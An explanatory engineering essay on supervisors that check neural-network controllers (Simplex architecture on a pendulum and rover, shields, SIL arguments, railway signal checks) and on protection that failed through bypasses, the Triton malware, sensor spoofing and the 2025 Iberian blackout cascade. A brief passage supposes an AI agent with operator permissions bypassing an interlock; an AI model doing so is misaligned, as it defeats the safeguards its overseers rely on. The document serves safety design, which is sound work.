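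Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the neural network, a trusted controller and a supervisor on one computer. A hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, divides the processor's cores, the memory and the devices between two software environments. The "rich" environment runs the neural network under Linux. The "safe" environment runs the controller and the supervisor, and only this environment can access the motors. If an attacker takes over the Linux side, the hypervisor should keep them out of the safe side.

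The first test used a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The network had 769 adjustable parameters and sent a new command every 4 milliseconds. The supervisor ran every 2 milliseconds and calculated an instability index from four numbers, which are the angles of the arm and pendulum and their speeds:

index = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of the four numbers and P is a matrix the researchers calculated in advance. They chose P so that the trusted controller should be able to recover the pendulum from any state with an index below 1. The supervisor switches to the trusted controller when the index reaches 1 and switches back only when it falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

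A simpler, invented index with just the pendulum's angle and speed shows what this achieves:

index = (angle / 10°)² + (speed / 50° per second)²

A pendulum that leans 6 degrees and is momentarily still has an index of 0.36, so the network keeps control. At the same angle but moving at 45 degrees a second, the index is 1.17 and the trusted controller takes over. A threshold on the angle alone would treat both cases the same. A full matrix can include a term that multiplies angle by velocity, so that the index is higher when the pendulum is falling away from upright than when it is swinging back.

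When someone pushed the real pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The supervisor switched to the trusted controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control. Nesti and colleagues also measured 10,000 repetitions of each step.

| Step | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the index | 0.17 microseconds | 0.38 microseconds |
| Choose the controller | 0.11 microseconds | 3.12 microseconds |
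| Send the state to the network and get a command back | 289 microseconds | 3,976 microseconds |

The supervisor's own calculations take almost no time, but the network's slowest output came only 24 microseconds before the 4-millisecond deadline, so a slightly busier computer could miss it. The supervisor also checks whether the latest command is fresh and can switch controllers if it isn't.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the pendulum's protection. The supervisor checks the pendulum's current state, but a bad command could push it beyond recovery before the next check. To guarantee recovery, the supervisor would have to predict the next state. The researchers left this out because computing time was limited and their region was conservative, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also tested the edge of the region in simulation, changing the pendulum's properties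 by up to 5 percent, and found no state from which the trusted controller failed. These results are good evidence that the protection works for this one pendulum, but they fall short of the proof that a Simplex design can in principle provide.

### A rover in a corridor

In the second test, a small wheeled rover drove along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long, with a right turn and a left turn. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, gave the network the free distance ahead and to each side, and the network set the speed and steering. A camera detected only the printed code that marked the end of the course.

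The supervisor used three zones around the rover. If an obstacle entered the outer zone, the supervisor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second, and if one entered the middle zone, to 1 metre a second. If an obstacle entered the inner zone, the supervisor stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The outer two zones are therefore software limiters, and the inner one is a latching trip.

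Nesti and colleagues tested the zones by commanding the rover to drive straight at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second, and judged the stopping margin sufficient. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. The link between the two environments added little delay, with more than 99 percent of test messages making the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. At 3 metres a second the rover covers 30 centimetres in one lidar cycle, and a faster link would not reduce that distance.

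They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, which normally stay below 1 metre a second. The rover weaved from side to side, and the supervisor slowed it several times, but it reached the end without stopping.

This run exposes a weakness in the assumption that the network could not command more than 1 metre a second. The researchers had relied on that limit when they made the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only two metres wide. But the limit was part of the component that the design treats as untrustworthy, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover still got through, but the side zones no longer had the safety margin that the designers had counted on. A fixed cap of 1 metre a second in the safe environment would have restored that margin with almost no drawback.

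### What a supervisor can judge

Danger often depends on several quantities at once, and a program can check them together. In the motor example, a supervisor that reads the arm's joint angle can allow 14 amperes where the arm presses lids onto boxes and only 2 amperes near the glass flasks.

A supervisor can also act earlier and more gently than an emergency brake. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a car's automatic emergency brake with a "shield", a supervisor that corrects risky commands, in a simulated parking scenario with pedestrians. In one illustrated case, the shield reduced the risk of a collision sooner and with less braking. In runs that used both, the emergency brake took priority whenever they disagreed. This order is sensible because the shield handles most situations and the simpler device can override it.

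*AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2022) notes that the hard part of a safety switch is deciding when it should act. It describes an alternative to switching between controllers, in which the learned controller only adjusts certain control values, each by no more than a fixed amount up or down. As with the stop on the tank's inlet valve, engineers then only have to show that the plant is safe within these bounds, and they don't have to decide when to take control away from the model.

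Engineers can also prove things about a supervisor that is simple enough. Take one that limits a robot's speed v according to the free distance d ahead:

v × T + v² / (2a) ≤ d

The supervisor allows a speed v only if vT + v²/(2a) is no more than the free distance ahead, where T is the time between checks and a is the robot's braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. Under this rule the robot can always stop before a stationary obstacle, whatever the network commands. With T = 0.1 seconds, a = 2 metres per second squared and a free distance of 1 metre, the limit is 1.81 metres per second. The proof applies to any network, unlike test drives, which cover only the network being tested.

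### A simple checker with full responsibility

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of the railway company Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland make the general case for such a design. They start from how engineers choose a safety integrity level, which is to consider what happens if the controller fails and treat the controller itself as a black box. A neural network in a dangerous role therefore needs the same level as a conventional controller would.

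IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe argue that this refers to programs that correct faults in a control system, and that a model doing ordinary control is a different case. But they also argue that a learned model is statistical, so it will sometimes be wrong even when its program works perfectly. Its errors must therefore count towards the failure probability allowed for the whole system.

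They work this out for about the simplest learning system possible. It measures one number and classifies an object as "left" if the number is below a threshold z and as "right" otherwise. If the measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread σ, the chance of wrongly classifying one as right is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe divide SIL 1's limit of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the algorithm. The system learns m and σ from a limited sample, so they also allow a probability γ for each that the true value lies outside its confidence interval:

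α + 2γ = 0.05, for example α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

An α of 0.025 puts the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. For SIL 4 the total is 0.0001. Dividing it in the same way leaves 0.000025 for α and moves the threshold to about 4.06 standard deviations. The result that far from the mean depends heavily on whether the measurements follow a normal distribution, and a few hundred examples can't show that they do. A network that classifies camera images has millions of inputs instead of one, and nobody knows the true distribution of any of them.

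Operating experience is no easier to rely on. Braband and Schäbe cite a requirement of about 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand machines running continuously would take about 34 years to reach the higher figure.

They see two ways to avoid this burden. Either the model has no dangerous role, as when it sits behind a data diode, or a conventional system checks all its decisions and blocks the dangerous ones. That system must be sufficiently simple and have the necessary SIL, and it is then fully responsible for safety. *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*, by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, calls such a checker a "guardian". If the guardian meets the target alone, the safety argument does not depend on the model's reliability, as with the glovebox wall.

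The argument is valid, but it assumes that a simpler algorithm can recognise every dangerous decision. This is plausible for the rover, because a lidar measures the distance to a wall directly. It is much less plausible where the model's job is to recognise something, such as a red railway signal, because the train wouldn't need a neural network if a simple program could do this reliably.

### Checking an answer without finding it

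Sometimes an answer is easier to check than to find. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), by CLEARSY, a developer of railway safety systems, proposes that a model examine camera images and report whether the track is free. An independent controller checks the result against rules, such as whether the rails are parallel, the right distance apart and plausibly curved. These checks should catch a model that mistakes a fence for a track. It is less clear how rules about the rails' shape would reveal a fallen branch that the model has overlooked.

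*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested a safety shield in a train simulation with a real image-recognition network. The shield had a map of the signals and accepted a detection only at a known position. This effectively removed false detections, in which the network reported a signal that wasn't there. But the train could still overrun a signal that the network had missed, and the probability of a dangerous situation remained high. A second checker, which examined the detections, also removed false ones when used alone. Using it with the shield gave worse results than using the shield alone, possibly because it rejected some correct detections, so that more signals were missed.

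The shield filters the network's detections, so it cannot act when the network misses a signal. A designer could instead make the train stop at every signal on the map unless the network has recognised it as clear. A missed signal would then cause a delay instead of an accident, just as a broken wire stops a motor with fail-safe wiring. The train would still pass a red signal that the network misread as green, so it would need another source for the signal's colour, such as a radio message from the signal itself.

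### What the supervisor shares with the model

The more context a supervisor uses, the more it depends on the same components as the model. On the rover, the lidar feeds both the network and the supervisor. If dirt on the lens hides an obstacle, the network drives towards it and the supervisor does not intervene. Both also run on one chip with one power supply. Nesti and colleagues rejected separate computers because small vehicles have tight limits on space, weight and power. That is reasonable for a research rover, but it makes the supervisor somewhat less independent of the network.

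The trusted side can also become complicated. For the pendulum, it ran on one processor core under a small real-time operating system. The rover needed drivers for its lidar and motors, so its safe environment ran a reduced version of Linux with standard robot software and ready-made components from suppliers. Nesti and colleagues report that this robot software sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A proof of the rover's safety would have to cover everything that the rule for the zones runs on, even though the rule itself may be short.

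A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world. The rover's wheels, for example, slipped on the corridor floor. If a robot under the braking rule above can brake only half as hard as its designer assumed, it hits the wall at about 1.3 metres a second, even though the supervisor has applied the rule exactly. Engineers can measure the braking on the worst floor they expect, but the supervisor doesn't detect when the floor gets worse.

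Supervisors that have to recognise their surroundings are harder still to trust. The US National Academies give the example of a driving system designed only for motorways in daylight and good weather. Such a system needs a detector that recognises when these conditions no longer hold. Satellite positioning can identify the road, but recognising fog may require a camera and a learned model. That model makes errors too, so the car may keep driving when it should not.

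A detector for unfamiliar objects has a similar weakness. Networks learn only the features they need for their training task. The National Academies mention a network that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones only in a way the network never had to learn, the detector will treat it as familiar. Engineers can leave some known objects out of training and test the detector on them, but they can't check before deployment whether those objects are typical of the ones it will encounter.

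Formal proof does not solve this yet. The National Academies reported in 2025 that methods for verifying neural networks were orders of magnitude behind the networks engineers use for perception. Researchers had mostly tested these methods on small networks and collections of tiny images. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning only in the sensor of its example system, because using it in the guards might make their behaviour unverifiable. The guards are then simple enough to check, but they still rely on the learned sensor's output.

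Supervisors that engineers can verify mostly work with distances, speeds and positions, while those that interpret a scene need the kind of model they are supposed to check. This is the main limit on the case for supervisors. But a supervisor doesn't always have to identify an object. The National Academies suggest that a car that can't identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can. A simple rule can require this for any unidentified object, and the car loses only a little time if the object turns out to be a plastic bag. The rule fails only if the system confidently misidentifies the object or fails to detect it.

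### Mistakes in the gate

A programmable gate avoids some of these problems because it can be much smaller than a supervisor with an operating system. But a file defines its circuits, and a design error in that file affects every gate that uses it.

Suppose the drones' gate stores the time in milliseconds as a 16-bit number, which returns to zero after 65.536 seconds. A token that is 65.6 seconds old then appears to be 64 milliseconds old. If the chip only compares the token's timestamp with its own clock, it can accept an old approval as a new one. This is almost the same mistake as the one-byte counter in the Therac-25, and moving it from software into a circuit doesn't correct it. With 32 bits, the clock would return to zero only after nearly 50 days, so a tester would be even less likely to notice the problem.

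Formal methods can find such errors in a small gate if someone has written down the right requirement. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security*, Andrew Johnson of the chip designer Imagination Technologies says that engineers also have to ask whether a tool introduces systematic errors into a design, and whether a testing tool detects errors correctly. Chip companies now also use AI to write tests. If the same model helps to write the gate's rules and the tests for them, both may contain the same misinterpretation of the specification.

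The National Academies recommend that a separate team verify a system with learned components and collect its own test data. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently and compare the results. For the drones, a second team might have asked what happens when the clock returns to zero. If nobody asks and the gate accepts an expired approval, the thrust clamp below the gate still limits the motors because it doesn't use the clock.

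## Protection that was bypassed, attacked or set off in a cascade

A cut-out that passes every bench test can still fail to protect people in service. Staff may have switched it off, an intruder may have changed its program, or it may work as intended and make the danger worse. All three have happened in large plants and power grids. No machine-learning model caused these events, but a bypassed interlock won't stop a command from either a model or an operator.

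### A cold start at Bayer CropScience

On August 28, 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two employees died, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), staff had departed from the written start-up procedure and bypassed critical safety devices.

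The vessel destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by heating it in a solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes. At about 135 °C it decomposes soon after entering the vessel, so little accumulates and the heat comes off gradually. In a cold vessel it accumulates, and if the vessel then warms up, all of it can decompose at once.

Interlocks were meant to keep the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was low enough and the liquid was circulating. They ran in the plant's control computer rather than in separate hardware. Bypassing the temperature or pressure interlock required a password that the operators were not supposed to have. The operators bypassed the temperature interlock anyway, as some of them were used to doing. The programmers of a newly installed control system had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

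This seemed reasonable because the operators thought the system held almost no methomyl. In their experience there was little so early in a start-up, and they found none when they opened the centrifuge that should have collected methomyl crystals. If they had been right, starting cold would have been harmless and the interlock would only have delayed them. They were also short of fresh solvent, partly because of a missing valve, and the vessel was the last step in the system that recovered solvent.

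In fact the methomyl had formed but stayed dissolved. Laboratory tests had already found as much as eight times the permitted concentration, but the staff were busy with faulty equipment and did not look at the results.

An operator opened the feed valve at 4 a.m., which the temperature interlock would have prevented if it had been active. The night shift did not tell the day shift, and by early evening the vessel held about 4,900 litres at 60 to 65 °C. Staff then started the circulation pump, and the temperature began to rise. It reached 141 °C shortly before 10:25 p.m., when a high-pressure alarm sounded. The vent pipe on the old vessel had often clogged, so the operator suspected another blockage and sent two colleagues to look. The vessel exploded at 10:33 and killed both of them.

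The vessel also had a pressure relief system that was mechanically separate from the interlocks and did not depend on the control computer. Its designers had sized it for liquid containing at most 1 percent methomyl, but the feed that day contained up to 40 percent. The relief system was large enough only if the interlocks and the sampling kept the concentration low.

A simpler barrier, a blanket of steel rope, worked better. It surrounded a tank about 20 metres away that held methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The blanket stopped flying debris and shielded the tank from a fire that burned for more than four hours. But it was not tested against the vessel itself, which weighed about 2.6 tonnes and flew the other way.

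Besides the bypasses, the CSB blames Bayer's failure to test and calibrate the equipment before the restart and to train the operators properly on the new control system. These failures help explain the bypasses, since people who spend days working around broken equipment have little reason to treat a protective device differently.

### Keeping track of a bypass

Some bypasses are necessary. A technician who tests a pressure trip on a running plant has to disable its output first, or the test will stop the plant. But even a short bypass can cause more missed demands than all the hardware faults in the device. The cut-out that a technician tests once a year fails on about 0.44 percent of demands. If staff also bypass it for three days a year, and demands are spread evenly, it misses another 3/365, or 0.82 percent. The total of 1.26 percent lowers it from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

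Dangerous commands are rarely spread evenly over the year. Staff tend to bypass protection during start-ups and repairs, when the plant is least predictable. If half of the year's dangerous commands come in the three days when the cut-out is bypassed, it misses half of them, however reliable its parts are.

Bayer's experience suggests that a password is not enough. A better arrangement requires someone outside the shift to approve each bypass, shows the bypass on the operators' screen, includes it in the handover to the next shift and ends it automatically. The Large Hadron Collider's bypass, for example, ends automatically when the beam becomes strong enough to do damage. At Bayer, the control system could have restored the temperature interlock as soon as methomyl production began. Although the evidence for such rules comes mostly from accidents where they were missing, not from controlled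 comparisons, the rules cost little.

Managers should also ask why people want the bypass. At Bayer, the operators controlled the vessel's level by hand because the outlet pipe clogged in automatic operation, and nobody had revised the written procedure. If staff bypass an interlock on most start-ups, either the interlock or the procedure needs to change. An AI agent with an operator's permissions could, like the operators, wrongly conclude that a vessel is empty and bypass an interlock, so it should have no access to the bypass permission.

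### Intruders in the safety controllers

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware known as Triton. The controllers, Triconex models from Schneider Electric, monitored the process separately from the ordinary control system and could shut the plant down if the process became dangerous.

The main official account is a US indictment unsealed in March 2022, which charges an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. Prosecutors allege that the malware was meant to disable the safety controllers so that the plant could run in a dangerous condition without shutting down. Instead, it caused two emergency shutdowns, and nobody was hurt.

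The controllers' own self-checks apparently caused the shutdowns. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and compare their results, and it moves the plant to a safe state if it finds a serious internal fault. The comparison protects well against a random fault in one processor, but a change loaded into all three can pass it. The intruders seem to have made a mistake that the checks could detect, which another group might avoid. The plant's engineers discovered the malware only after the second shutdown, in August. A thorough investigation of the first, in June, might have revealed it two months earlier.

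The controllers also had a physical key switch that, in its normal position, blocks changes to the program, but staff had left it in the position that allows them. As at Bayer, people had probably turned off a protection for legitimate work and not turned it back on. An alarm that sounds whenever the key is in that position is a cheap remedy. Plants can also keep safety controllers on a separate network and export their readings over a one-way link.

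### What a plain relay gives up

A plain electromechanical relay has no program and no network connection. Its wiring determines its logic, so anyone who wants to change that logic has to open the cabinet. An intruder on the plant's network could send dangerous commands to the equipment, so that the relay is needed more often, but could not raise the threshold at which it acts. This does not apply to the many protective relays in power grids that are now small computers with network ports.

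The simplicity of relay circuits makes the protection less flexible. If a reactor makes five products, each with its own safe temperature limit, a programmable controller can select the right one for each batch. With relays, the designer has to install five circuits and a way to choose between them, or use the lowest limit for every product and accept spurious trips.

Diagnosis is even harder with a relay, which cannot detect its own welded contact, whereas a programmable controller can test itself continuously. If the controller finds 90 percent of dangerous faults immediately and the plant stops for repairs, only the other 10 percent can stay hidden until the yearly test. With the same rate of dangerous faults as the cut-out above, the probability of failure on demand falls from 0.0044 to 0.00044. The controller can also record which sensor caused a trip and when, while with a relay the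 engineer usually has to guess.

For most trips on a large plant, these advantages probably outweigh the risk of an attack if the network is well guarded. For the few hazards that could kill many people, designers can add a hardwired trip or a relief valve that works on a different principle, which an intruder would have to defeat in person. This second device helps only if it is strong enough to cope when the first has failed completely, as the relief system at Bayer shows.

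### Trips that raised the voltage

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Devices that disconnect power plants when the voltage gets too high played a central part.

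A grid carries reactive power as well as the power that does useful work. Reactive power, measured in megavars (MVAr), flows back and forth between parts of the network. Absorbing it lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. So when large plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) in the last minute and a half, they also absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025).

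| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

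The three groups of disconnections add up to 2,010 MW. Including the earlier reductions, the loss was more than 2,500 MW in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page report.

On the Spanish grid, each trip made the overvoltage worse, whereas a cut-out that disconnects an overloaded motor ends the overload. The plants near Granada were absorbing 165 MVAr just before they disconnected. Without them, the voltage rose for every plant still connected, and more protective devices reached their thresholds.

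Grid operators had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have absorbed more reactive power. But staff had to connect them by hand, and only about 58 percent of the capacity was connected at 12:32. Albustami and Taha cite the expert panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

Automatic load shedding, another protective system, then disconnected customers in both countries. It responds to a fall in the grid's frequency, which normally means that there is too little generation, but the problem here was overvoltage. The load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports from the Spanish government's investigation that it may have added to the collapse, because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

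### Plants that disconnected too early

Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Power plants could disconnect above 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some plants could therefore disconnect as soon as the voltage passed the grid's upper limit, and the others had a margin of only 5 kV.

Many plants did not meet even these requirements. Some had thresholds below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the rules. The true number may be higher. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify the cause of some trips because the plants' owners had no fault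 recordings.

Some devices also measured the voltage in a different place from the grid operator. The first large trip, near Granada, happened when the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, within the normal European range. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side caused overvoltage on the 220 kV side of the substations that connect many renewable plants. A device on the 220 kV side can trip while control room operators see an acceptable voltage.

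The Spanish government largely blamed the grid operator, while the operator pointed to irregular disconnections by power plants. Both explanations fit the sequence of events. Better voltage control would have kept the voltage below the thresholds, and the controls would have had more time to work if the thresholds had been correct.

### A hundred cut-outs that act as one

Two identical cut-outs can fail together, but on the Spanish grid most of the devices worked, and the harm came from their working together. A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose N equal plants have thresholds scattered at random over a range of W kilovolts, and each trip raises the voltage for the others by δ kilovolts. Each trip then causes on average

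r = Nδ / W

further trips. Take 100 plants and a rise of 0.2 kV per trip. If the thresholds are spread over 40 kV, r is 0.5, and a first trip leads to an average of 1/(1 − r), or 2, trips in total. If they all lie within 10 kV, r is 2. Each trip then causes two more, and the cascade usually continues until nearly every plant is off. The hundred cut-outs now behave like one very large cut-out, although each owner has installed a separate device and may have tested it carefully.

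Reducing δ is better than spreading the thresholds further apart, because devices with the lowest thresholds would then trip needlessly and those with the highest might not protect the equipment. If the remaining plants automatically absorb enough extra reactive power to cancel three quarters of each rise before the next device acts, r falls from 2 to 0.5 with the same thresholds. A short delay in each device gives the plants time to do this.

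The expert panel's simulations support this approach. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more heavy rotating machinery, which steadies the frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The panel recommends that plants respond to voltage, that shunt reactors switch automatically and that Spain keep to the 420 kV limit. Operators should also compare protection settings with the requirements and investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, before such disconnections contribute to a larger failure.

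Checking each device separately does not show how they will interact. Albustami and Taha's method calculates the voltage at every protective device after a possible event and predicts which devices will trip next. In simulations of four test grids and a larger one with conditions like Spain's, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the devices' reaction time. It can also identify plants with too little data for a safe conclusion. A real grid might have many such plants, given the missing recordings in Spain.

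Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, a similar collapse in North Macedonia took two and a half hours. Early on May 18, 2025, the voltage on the country's 400 kV grid approached 450 kV at several substations. According to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026), two transformers tripped at 02:26. Staff reconnected them, but both tripped again. By 04:59 every transformer connecting the 400 kV and 110 kV grids had disconnected, and the whole 110 kV grid, which supplies the country's customers, had lost power.

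The staff had far more time to act than their Spanish colleagues, but the country had no shunt reactors to lower the voltage. Each device protected its transformer, but customers still lost power. The panel recommends a protection strategy for the whole system, distinct from the protection of individual equipment. The grid operator has ordered a shunt reactor with automatic voltage control, which should enter service by 2027.

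The same effect can occur in one room. Suppose six robot arms share a 48-volt supply that cannot take power back. Four are braking and return 100 watts each, while the other two are lifting and use 200 watts each. If an overvoltage cut-out disconnects one of the lifting arms, the surplus 200 watts charges the supply's capacitors. With a capacitance of 0.1 farads, the voltage rises from 48 to 60 volts in about a third of a second, which may disconnect the other lifting arm too. Arms controlled by copies of one model are more likely to brake at the same moment than arms controlled by separate operators. Designers usually fit a resistor that switches on at high voltage and turns the surplus into heat, so that no cut-out has to act.

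### Deceived sensors and worn parts

A protective device can also act on a false measurement. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles with learned control, notes that false laser signals can make a lidar worse at detecting obstacles and that false satellite signals can corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position. It adds that an unlucky reflection can cause the same error as a deliberate attack.

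A robot whose speed limit depends on its distance from a person will move too fast if a false lidar signal makes the person seem farther away. If the person appears to be at four times the true distance, the limit is four times too high. A second lidar of the same type may be fooled in the same way, but a pressure-sensitive bumper responds to touch instead of light, and a motor that cannot exceed a safe speed needs no sensor. Feng and colleagues argue for combining software checks with hardware safeguards suited to the particular machine. They also propose measuring how quickly hardware interlocks respond, which would show whether a safeguard still works as fast as its designer assumed.

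That speed can change with age, as springs weaken, contacts burn and brake linings wear thin. A proof test checks for such hidden faults by triggering the protection on purpose. Without one, a device can be out of order for a long time unnoticed. At Bayer, the only air monitors near enough to detect toxic chemicals from the damaged unit were not working on the night of the explosion. The company said the fire had consumed all the toxic chemicals, but nobody had measurements to confirm it.

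A proof test helps only with the faults it can find. Suppose a technician presses a test button every year that checks the relay but not the contactor behind it, and that this finds 80 percent of the dangerous faults. The others stay hidden until someone replaces the equipment after ten years. With the cut-out's failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the probability of failure on demand is

0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044 ≈ 0.012

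This is almost three times the 0.0044 for a complete test, so it is usually worth testing the whole chain from the sensor to the part that cuts the power. After the test, the technician has to remove any bypass and have a second person check that the protection is active again.

Even a complete test can miss a wrong setting. If a plant's relay is set to 425 kV and disconnects at exactly 425 kV, the relay passes the test, although the rules may require the plant to stay connected up to 435 kV. The relay's settings only show what someone entered, so the tester needs the required value from the grid operator.
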